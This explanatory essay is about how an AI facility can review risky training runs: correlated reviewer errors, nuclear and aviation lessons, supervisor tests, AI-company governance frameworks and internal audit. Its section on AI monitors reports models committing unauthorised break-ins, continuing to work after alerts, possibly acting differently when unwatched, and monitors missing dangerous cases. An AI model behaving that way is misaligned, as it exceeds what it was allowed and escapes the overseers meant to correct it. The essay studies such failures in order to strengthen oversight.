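Faulty equipment can have the same effect. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. The analysts put the chance of a wrong set-up at 1%, and assumed that nine times out of ten he would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. The chance that he miscalibrates all three is therefore one in a thousand. If the three errors were unrelated, each with a 1% chance, it would be one in a million. Likewise, a flawed set of safety tests at an AI facility could mislead every reviewer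 who uses it.

Two reviewers who never meet and who work from different data can still miss the same dangers, because some dangers are harder to see than others. Suppose four-fifths of dangers are fairly obvious and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the remaining fifth are subtle and each reviewer misses 42%. Each reviewer still misses 10% of dangers overall. If all dangers were equally hard to see, both reviewers would miss the same danger 1% of the time. Here they both miss about 3.6% of dangers, and almost all of those are subtle ones.

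Software provides a direct test of this, because several programmers can write programs for the same job and researchers can count how often those programs fail on the same input. The blog Shape of Code compares such counts with the number that would be expected if the programs failed independently. In an older experiment, which it calls KL, two or more programs would be expected to fail on 127 inputs, but they failed on 1,255. For Pascal programs written by language models, the expected number was 6 and the actual number was 426. These are mistakes in writing code, not reviewing it, but they are a good reason not to count several AI models as several independent reviewers.

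Sealing a facility probably makes all this worse. Few people have clearance, and those people often trained in the same small field and may all rely on the same internal test results.

### How often people miss each other's errors

Swain and Guttmann estimated that someone doing a routine check of another person's work with a written checklist misses 10% of errors, the same rate as in the example, although they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. They doubled the estimate to 20% for checks without written material. They halved it to 5% for unusual, one-off checks, which people approach more alertly. When the checker takes her own measurements, they estimated a miss rate of 1%.

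The handbook extrapolates from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from its writers' experience in weapons production, because they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when they watched passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of fault at once. All three conditions are likely to apply to someone reviewing AI training runs. The handbook also assumes that the checker can see the error without interpreting anything, whereas a reviewer at an AI facility has to judge whether a set of tests would reveal an ability that nobody has seen yet. The reviewer's miss rate could easily be well above 10%, though better information would lower it.

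Swain and Guttmann recommended assuming that a second checker of the same routine work misses 50% of errors and that a third adds nothing. They argued that later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the task as make-work. They cite an experiment at an electronics plant in which the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% more each. The three rounds together found about 75%, compared with the 83% expected from three independent inspections at 45%. Inspections after the sixth round found practically nothing. The participants knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so ordinary staff would probably do worse.

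All these estimates assume the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct setting for a bolt in his own instructions, then watch the meter on the wrench while the assembler tightened it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the setting. The assembler then watched the inspector instead of the meter and stopped tightening when the inspector told him it was fine. An analyst who credited this inspector with catching nine errors in ten would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

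### When more checkers make a place less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure through shared causes of failure, shirking, and overcompensation. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards should not be treated like spare machine parts that have no effect on each other. He added that the same problem arises in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

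Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit of an extra person and can also add risk. Each new guard brings some risk as well as some protection, because a guard who is secretly working for thieves can let them past all his colleagues. Likewise, each extra reviewer adds to the risk of a leak, which the facility can reduce by giving her access only to what she needs. To reduce shared mistakes, the facility can choose reviewers with different training, let each of them run or order her own tests, and keep them from discussing a proposal until both have reached a view. Finding reviewers with different training may mean bringing in someone from outside the small group who already have clearance.

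Shirking means people try less hard when they know others are doing the same job. If two independent reviewers each relax and miss 32% of dangers, together they miss about as many as one careful reviewer who misses 10%. If their misses are highly dependent, the benefit of the second reviewer disappears once each misses about 17%.

Swain and Guttmann rejected a related fear, that people work carelessly when they know someone will check them. They argued that if the checker catches nine errors in ten, the worker would have to make ten times as many errors before the check did more harm than good, and they knew of no case where this had happened. The argument is convincing for a checker that good, but much weaker for one who catches only half the errors, because the worker would then have to make only twice as many.

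A facility can discourage shirking by making each reviewer responsible for a different part of the proposal and requiring her signed opinion before she sees the other's. Signatures alone would not have helped at the assembly plant, so the facility also has to pay and test its reviewers in a way that rewards attention.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because the protection seems better. Suppose the manager, reassured by having two reviewers, lets teams submit bolder proposals. If the reviewers are highly dependent, a rise from 4 dangerous proposals a year to 8 leaves the facility worse off than it was with one reviewer. With fully independent reviewers, the number would have to rise above 40. The remedy is to set the limits on what teams may propose before adding reviewers, and to have someone other than the manager decide whether to relax them.

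Shared causes are probably the most serious of the three. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and its results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Shared causes made the system less secure as it grew, and shirking wasted guards and made the shared failures worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they fit the arithmetic, in which a modest amount of shirking does far more damage when the reviewers already tend to make the same mistakes.

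### Estimating what everyone missed

A facility can estimate how many dangers all its reviewers missed from how much the reviewers' findings overlap. The mathematician George Pólya devised the method for two proofreaders (*Cardinalities in proofreading*, 2025). If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same errors, the text contains roughly *a* × *b* / *c* errors in total.

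Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a plan for a training run, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests she finds about 80% of the flaws in the plan. If her 12 flaws are 80% of the total, the plan has 15. Together the reviewers found 14 different flaws, so about one remains undetected.

The method needs a fair number of findings, so it suits flaws in plans better than dangerous proposals, of which the example has only four a year. It also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both reviewers notice the same obvious flaws and overlook the same subtle ones, their lists overlap too much and the method underestimates how many they missed. If their lists are identical, the formula implies that they missed nothing, even if one reviewer copied from the other.

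## What must a supervisor know to judge the work?

A supervisor often has to judge work he could not do himself. He can let nearly every danger through without noticing that anything is wrong, whereas a reviewer who misses 10% of dangers still recognises the other 90%.

Suppose the manager asks to continue the three-month training run and reports that the half-trained model solved 24 of 200 hacking tasks, below the facility's limit of 40. A supervisor who knows how such tests work would ask how long the model had for each task, what tools it had, and how hard the testers had tried to get its best performance, because changing any of these could raise the score above the limit. Without that knowledge, a supervisor wouldn't know to ask. He asks what he would ask about any project, such as whether it is on schedule and whether the reviewer has seen the request. The manager answers truthfully,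 and he accepts her summary and signs. The file now shows that a supervisor approved the tests, although nobody above the manager has examined whether they were any good.

More paperwork would not help the supervisor. If the reviewer objects and the manager disagrees, the supervisor hears incompatible claims from two experts and will probably side with the one he knows better. He would have much the same conversation about a well-tested run as about a badly tested one, so his approval is very weak evidence of how well a run was tested.

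To judge the work, the manager needs three things. He must understand the technology well enough to know what a test result does not settle. He must also know how hazardous organisations fail, for instance by letting people grade their own work or by treating a long quiet period as proof of safety. Finally, he must be willing to refuse. People often have one of these without the others. A brilliant machine-learning researcher may never ask who wrote the summary, while a former reactor inspector may ask but be unable to judge the answer. Either might approve the work anyway, because refusing would leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

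### Three Mile Island and the engineer on shift

On 28 March 1979, equipment faults started an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It would have stayed fairly minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. Other inquiries blamed the accident on operator error. In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators had erred but asked why. It found that their training might have been adequate for normal running but paid too little attention to serious accidents. Even the senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to interpret what they saw.

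Operator candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark. The training simulator could not show coolant pressure falling while the water level in the pressuriser rose, which is what the operators faced that morning. The NRC did not require the station manager or the unit superintendent to hold a licence, only to have enough training to sit the senior operators' examination. Neither man took part in training the operators.

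The President's Commission also criticised the regulators and the industry for letting their belief that the plants were safe enough become a conviction after years in which no member of the public had come to harm, and for equating following the rules with being safe. They had studied the bursting of a huge pipe in great detail but neglected combinations of small faults, which are more likely and depend more on the operators. The commission added that the plant's owner had paid too little attention to the special qualifications managers need in nuclear power.

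The NRC then required plants to have a shift technical advisor. NRC's *Task I.A* lists this among several measures meant to give every shift enough qualified people. The advisor works on site and has engineering competence. The job is to assess what is happening during an accident and to study operating experience so that staff can learn from earlier events. The advisor helps the operators understand the plant but does not take command of it.

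The NRC considered this the best short-term solution and later gave plants a choice. According to an NRC letter on the policy, a plant can keep a separate advisor or give the role to one of its senior operators. Combining the roles means that someone with engineering knowledge can give orders. Its drawback is that the person directing an emergency response must also consider whether everyone has misunderstood the situation.

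An AI facility could copy the separate version fairly cheaply. Each shift would include one engineer who does not run the experiments and whose job is to work out what unexpected results mean. This engineer should come from outside the research team, because a member of the team would tend to share its expectations.

### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve design changes on its behalf. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had flight-control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

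The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, to examine the 737 MAX's certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function and had spread the details over long, fragmented documents (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let a single sensor trigger it, but did not fully tell the FAA about this change (AviationPros, *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*). The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the new design, and the panel found that they had "inadequate awareness" of the system (Insurance Journal, 2019).

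The FAA was in the same position as the supervisor who signs for the training run. It knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate, so it left most of that work to Boeing. Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

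Concealment explains part of this. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accuses Boeing of trying in several cases to keep critical information from regulators, and even an expert regulator can be deceived. But the report also describes an earlier failure in which the FAA did have the relevant document. After batteries on two Boeing 787s caught fire in 2013, accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing. Boeing had the same weakness internally. The report concludes that the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

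The FAA had also contributed to one of the mistakes it was supposed to catch. Boeing relied on FAA guidance when it assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond in a certain way. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found that the pilots in the two crashes had not responded that way. An extra check by the same regulator would probably not have found this shared-cause error.

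The experts disagree about whether a broader review would have helped. Boeing sought approval for the MAX as an amended version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed. The committee's staff thought that treating it as a new aircraft might have exposed the danger. A range of experts had consistently told a separate committee, set up by the Transportation Department, that this would have made no difference. An AI facility will face the same issue whenever a manager describes a training run as a modest update to a model her supervisor has already approved. The supervisor should at least be able to ask what else the update might change.

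A regulator does not have to do everything itself. According to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*, the international panel wrote that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged. But the panel also found evidence that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who held FAA authority, and the department's auditors concluded that the arrangement did not give such employees enough independence. The auditors made 14 recommendations and list two as still open, including one to update the rules on introducing new technology into existing aircraft models.

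### What AI experts know about AI safety

The board of technical experts that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need members qualified to assess AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence that not every distinguished machine-learning researcher would qualify.

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that about 10% replied. The final sample was 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship. Respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas on a five-point scale.

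| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | How to evaluate and control systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
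| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised ideas in their own field. Only 2% did not know logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 41% did not know Markov random fields, a more advanced one.

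Every supervisor has to judge whether a misbehaving AI can always be turned off. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who already worry about AI probably read more about it, so this doesn't show that learning about the subject changes minds. When Field had participants read a short text on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed, so a briefing paper before a board meeting may also have little effect.

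Knowing the vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of understanding. About half the respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term for this idea. The sample was small, people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and Field did not set out to survey company directors, so his results cannot show how competent any particular laboratory's board is. They do suggest that anyone appointing a machine-learning expert to a safety committee should check what that person knows about safety.

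### How much expertise a supervisor can borrow

A supervisor can make up for gaps in his own knowledge by hiring outside evaluators, but there are few of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in autumn 2026, cites an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Outside evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and eventually got four days. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said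 the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms.

More time would not solve every problem with evaluations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a test result means much outside the test setting. Even so, evaluations are among the best evidence anyone has about a model's safety. A supervisor who relies on one should know enough to ask what the evaluators left out for lack of time, and whether those omissions matter to his decision.

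### Supervising with the help of AI

A supervisor can also use AI systems to help judge the work, by having them monitor experiments as they run and summarise the records afterwards. Their main advantage is that they can check far more material than a person can. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins, and one person spending five minutes on each would need 11,750 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Software also doesn't get bored, which matters because human inspectors do worst when faults are rare.

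The drawback is that the supervisor sees only what the AI picks out. Field's survey is a small example. He used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews, then turned the top nine into survey questions. An objection that Claude missed could have reached the survey only if Field had noticed it himself.

The same limit applies to supervision on a larger scale. Suppose an AI monitor flags 1% of the 141,000 transcripts as suspicious, and the supervisor reads all 1,410, which takes about three weeks. If the monitor fails to flag one in ten dangerous cases, the supervisor will miss those cases too, however careful and expert he is.

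Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help him find common faults, but not rare ones. Anthropic eventually counted four cases of unauthorised access. Someone who read 300 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. He could test the monitor more efficiently by planting known examples and seeing whether it flags them.

AI monitors may also share the blind spots of the models they watch, particularly if the same company trained both, just as language models that write the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Monitors are also hard to test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned, in a statement quoted by NPR, that models have become so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen is more reassuring about current systems, and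 sees fairly strong evidence that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. For now, the more likely problem is that a model leaves an important detail out of a summary because it did not recognise that the detail mattered.

Quick detection doesn't guarantee a quick decision either. In the OpenAI incident of September 2026, the model kept working long after staff had received an alert. A facility should therefore use AI to search its records, but have the supervisor read the original records of the most serious cases and write down his own view before he opens the AI's summary.

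### A test for supervisors

A facility could test its supervisors before they start and regularly afterwards, as nuclear plants do with their operators. The test should cover reading, asking, reproducing and refusing. Supervisors should have to pass every part, so that a good average cannot make up for failing the most important one.

For the reading part, the examiner gives the candidate a full report on an old set of safety tests, with the summary removed. The candidate has a day to write down what the results establish and what they leave open. If, for example, the report covers only the version of a model with its safety filters on, while staff inside the facility use one without them, a candidate who misses this should fail.

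The examiner then gives the candidate a manager's monthly report that is accurate but omits something important, such as the substance of a reviewer's objection. The candidate has to ask for the missing information. Asking whether the review is complete is not enough, since the manager can truthfully say yes.

Reproducing a result means having someone repeat it and judging whether the two results agree. The supervisor does not need to write the code, but he should choose which result to repeat, pick an engineer who does not work for the manager, and decide beforehand how large a difference would worry him. If the model solved 24 of 200 tasks the first time, a second score of 20 or 30 is ordinary variation. A score of 50 means something differed between the two tests, and he should find out what before he approves anything.

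Willingness to refuse is the hardest quality to test. The facility can run an exercise in which a manager asks for urgent approval, a key test is missing, and each day of delay is expensive. Refusing is easier in an exercise than in real life, so the people who appoint supervisors should also ask candidates when they last stopped something costly and what happened to them afterwards. Even a brave supervisor may give in if he could be fired for refusing.

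Few people would do all four parts well. A supervisor could rely on an advisor for much of the reading and reproducing, as a reactor crew relies on its shift technical advisor, as long as the advisor does not report to the manager. The supervisor should not delegate the asking or the refusing, because only those parts give his approval any value.

The obvious objection, which is largely true, is that the only people who could pass such a test come from the AI laboratories. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR, a leading evaluation non-profit, discloses that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees.

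However, the objection applies mainly to technical knowledge. Bloomfield himself worked in nuclear safety before he worked on AI evaluations. The twelve members of the commission on Three Mile Island included a state governor, a sociologist, a trade union president and a woman who lived near the plant, but only one professor of nuclear engineering. They produced a searching account of the accident in six months. But they had a technical staff and could take testimony under oath, and explaining an accident is easier than predicting one.

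A facility will still need some former laboratory staff among its supervisors or their advisors. Their past employment matters less than who pays them now and whether they hope to return to the industry. The Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA were still working for Boeing. A former laboratory engineer would be much freer to refuse approval if a public body paid her salary, she had sold her shares, and she had agreed not to return to the industry for several years. Those terms would put off some good candidates, so the public body would probably have to pay well.

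## Who inside the organisation reviews the manager's decisions?

A supervisor willing to refuse can do little if the rules let the manager go ahead without him. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules on who reviews decisions about their most dangerous models. As far as outsiders know, none runs a fully sealed laboratory, but their rules are the best public examples of how a sealed one might divide such decisions.

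Suppose the three-month training run has finished and the research team wants to use the new model in the facility's research. The model would write code, start experiments and work inside the company's systems, but customers would not have access to it. Before this internal deployment begins, somebody has to gather evidence about the model and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. Other people may advise on the decision or be able to reverse it.

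### At OpenAI, the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones, so it would cover the research team's model.

Staff first test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research, and put the results in a report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, they write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, what protections are in place, how well these work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests, or find the protections inadequate and suggest better ones.

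The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and can accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, because OpenAI does not want it to be able to "filibuster". He or his designate appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. The group therefore only reviews, and it is not very independent, since a member who objected often could lose the seat within a year.

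Only the board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require him to wait for the committee before staff start using a model. If the committee next met a month later, the model could already have written a good deal of the company's code.

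OpenAI's required protections before internal use depend on the danger a model poses. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon needs tight security during internal use, but needs safeguards against misuse only before release. A model that could automate serious cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a model that helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineering assistant would, the framework lists only tight security. OpenAI adds a report on possible misbehaviour if a model could carry out a long series of harmful actions alone. An AI research facility would probably reach the threshold for research ability first, and that threshold has the lightest requirements.

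At the highest level of danger, which OpenAI calls Critical, the company is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached this level in hacking. The company paused part of the work but let some training and testing of Astra continue where it met new security requirements. Despite the rule to halt, someone had the discretion to judge those requirements good enough, and OpenAI did not name that person.

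A review tied to deployment can also come too late. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored all the other work in which models used tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. This would bring reviewers in months earlier, but the company was still writing the rules. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company held a safety review before each stage, including internal deployment, and might take a decision to the Safety Advisory Group. Whoever chooses which decisions the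 group sees therefore also limits what it can object to.

OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for internal use. It then records its reasons and the circumstances in which they would no longer hold. A supervisor could use such a record to reopen the decision when circumstances change. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risk for European purposes, but the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides.

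The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A manager could therefore be right that a danger falls below the Preparedness Framework's threshold even when it is well above the legal one.

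### Who sits on OpenAI's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it. When it began in May 2024, three directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive, led it, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). Altman was therefore helping to check his own company's decisions. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor.

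In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He also attends meetings of the company's board as an observer without a vote. He had helped pioneer training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, and later advised the US government on AI standards. According to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he wrote on joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

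Few people could be better qualified for the job, and a company wanting a committee that rarely objects probably would not have chosen him. But he can only judge what he sees. The framework lets the committee require information from the chief executive, which helps only if its members know what to ask for. If staff could send the group's objections directly to the committee, its members would not have to guess what to request.

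### Two signatures at Anthropic, councils at Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to make sure the company follows its safety policy. Under the policy that applied in 2025, technical staff wrote a report on what a new model could do, and colleagues and sometimes outside experts commented on it. The chief executive and the officer then decided together. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it.

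The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its directors. It can replace directors who do not do their job, but it cannot veto a particular model. Anthropic also committed to having the board approve changes to the policy.

This chain improves on OpenAI's because the chief executive needs a second signature and the board hears of the decision before the model goes into use, rather than whenever it next looks. The second signature is a weaker check if the signer also wants the model released. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role of second signer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He could understand the evidence, but he also had a large part in the research he was reviewing.

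In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around public safety plans and risk reports, and dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. The 2025 arrangement is still a good example of shared authority, but it is no longer a reliable guide to what Anthropic must do.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Its February 2025 framework assigned internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a danger threshold. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. It gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, but Rickover's objection to shared responsibility applies to the councils.

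### Scoring twelve companies' rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety rules of twelve AI companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave their reasons and the passages they relied on.

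Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing anything new. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the median was 20% and the best available practices would have scored 75%.

Board oversight was especially weak. Only three of the twelve companies had a board-level risk committee, and nine scored 10% or less on board oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it properly. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

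These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their standard also came from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a company that rejected his approach to risk management would score badly. Still, the finding about boards depends little on fine judgements. If a company has a risk committee but doesn't mention it in its safety rules, outsiders have no reason to rely on the committee.

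Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But a violation is hard to prove when the company promised only to consider something, so the law may encourage vaguer promises.

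The scores are from December 2025, and several companies have since changed their arrangements. OpenAI has named the Irish board as its European overseer and promised to publish the reasons for important changes to its legal framework within 30 days. Anthropic has replaced the policy that earned the top score. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If the signatories keep to it, more of them will have the committee that most of the twelve lacked. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a committee that meets twice a year to hear the chief executive's account would satisfy its wording but do little for safety.

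### Owners, monitors and auditors

Large companies in other industries often divide these jobs according to the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The people who do the work, and their managers, are responsible for its risks. A separate group of specialists, such as a safety or compliance department, sets standards and monitors how they manage those risks. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board.

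In the example, the research team and the manager are responsible for the risk of using the new model. A safety team outside the manager's control checks the tests and monitors how staff use the model. Auditors later check both the manager and the safety team. If the safety team had approved all forty requests it received, the auditors would want to see whether it had ever asked for a new test.

The separation matters most between owners and monitors, because they work together every week. Monitors whose pay and promotion depend on the research director become, in effect, a cautious part of the research team. Auditors may discover this, but only after many decisions have been made.

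Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including all three companies, similarly agree to say who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who monitors them, and who provides assurance that the whole process works. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development, so a chief science officer would be a doubtful choice. The company chooses who provides the assurance, but the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

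Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, was among the first to argue that AI companies need internal auditors. He argued that tests of a model cannot show whether the organisation around it works. Outside evaluators might find that a model can write malicious software but not learn that hundreds of employees can copy the model. Internal auditors could find that out, because they are supposed to have access to everything.

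Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) took up his argument in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* and worked out the practical choices. A company has to decide what its auditors examine, who employs them, how often they visit and what they may see. The table gives their comparison of the options for what auditors examine, with examples from the internal deployment above.

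| Auditors examine | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether the danger tests reflect what it can really do | Quickly | High | High |
| The systems around it | Whether the logs record what staff and the model do | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who approved the deployment, and on what evidence | Slowly | Low | Low |
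| All of these together | Whether the approval matched the evidence and the safeguards | Slowly | High | Medium |

A sealed facility should probably start by auditing its systems and governance, because reviewers already examine each model and good computer security auditors are much easier to find than people who can judge a new kind of danger test. But an audit of governance alone can miss a serious danger. Auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for the 737 MAX, and the aircraft was still dangerous. At least some audits should therefore trace a single decision from the approval back to the test data.

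Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This suits a sealed facility quite well, because the chief auditor can hold the highest clearance and read everything, while a specialist sees only the records needed for one job, perhaps in a room that no copies can leave. Outsourcing all the auditing would make the auditors more independent of management, but it would also give more people access to secrets.

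Annual audits would be too slow on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about three would appear between audits. They suggest different intervals for different subjects. For example, the facility could check its access records continuously and its committees once a year.

The hardest choice is how much access to give the auditors, because the people running a facility that restricts information will be tempted to restrict the auditors too. Auditors who see only organisation charts and written policies can establish that the facility has a rule about reviewing deployments, but not that anyone obeys it. They could learn much more from incident records and staff interviews, and they would need a monitoring system's logs and code to test whether it works.

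Gomez and colleagues base all this on auditing standards and published research rather than on a trial at an AI company, so their estimates of costs and delays are informed guesses. They also repeat Schuett's own doubts that audits may slow releases, that few auditors understand frontier AI, and that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company whose founders still run it. The last doubt is the most serious. Barings' auditors recommended the right remedy for Leeson's double role, but nobody carried it out. A board that receives an audit report has to set a date for each remedy and ask for proof on that date.

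Auditors would also arrive too late to stop the research team's model from going into use. In 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed arrangements for governing internal deployment. The company would write rules on which staff, and which other AI systems, may use an unreleased model and for what. A technical team would run the safeguards daily, and an oversight board would supervise that team. The company would also share selected information about internal use with the government. The proposal closes a gap, since rules written for product launches may never apply to a model that has no launch. However, an oversight board that the chief executive appoints and can ignore would have the same weakness as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

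### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A board's greatest power is to dismiss the chief executive. Four of OpenAI's six directors used it on 17 November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board belonged to a non-profit that legally controlled the company, and no investor had a vote, so on paper few chief executives were easier to remove.

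Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees also owned shares, and the crisis endangered a sale they expected to profit from. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

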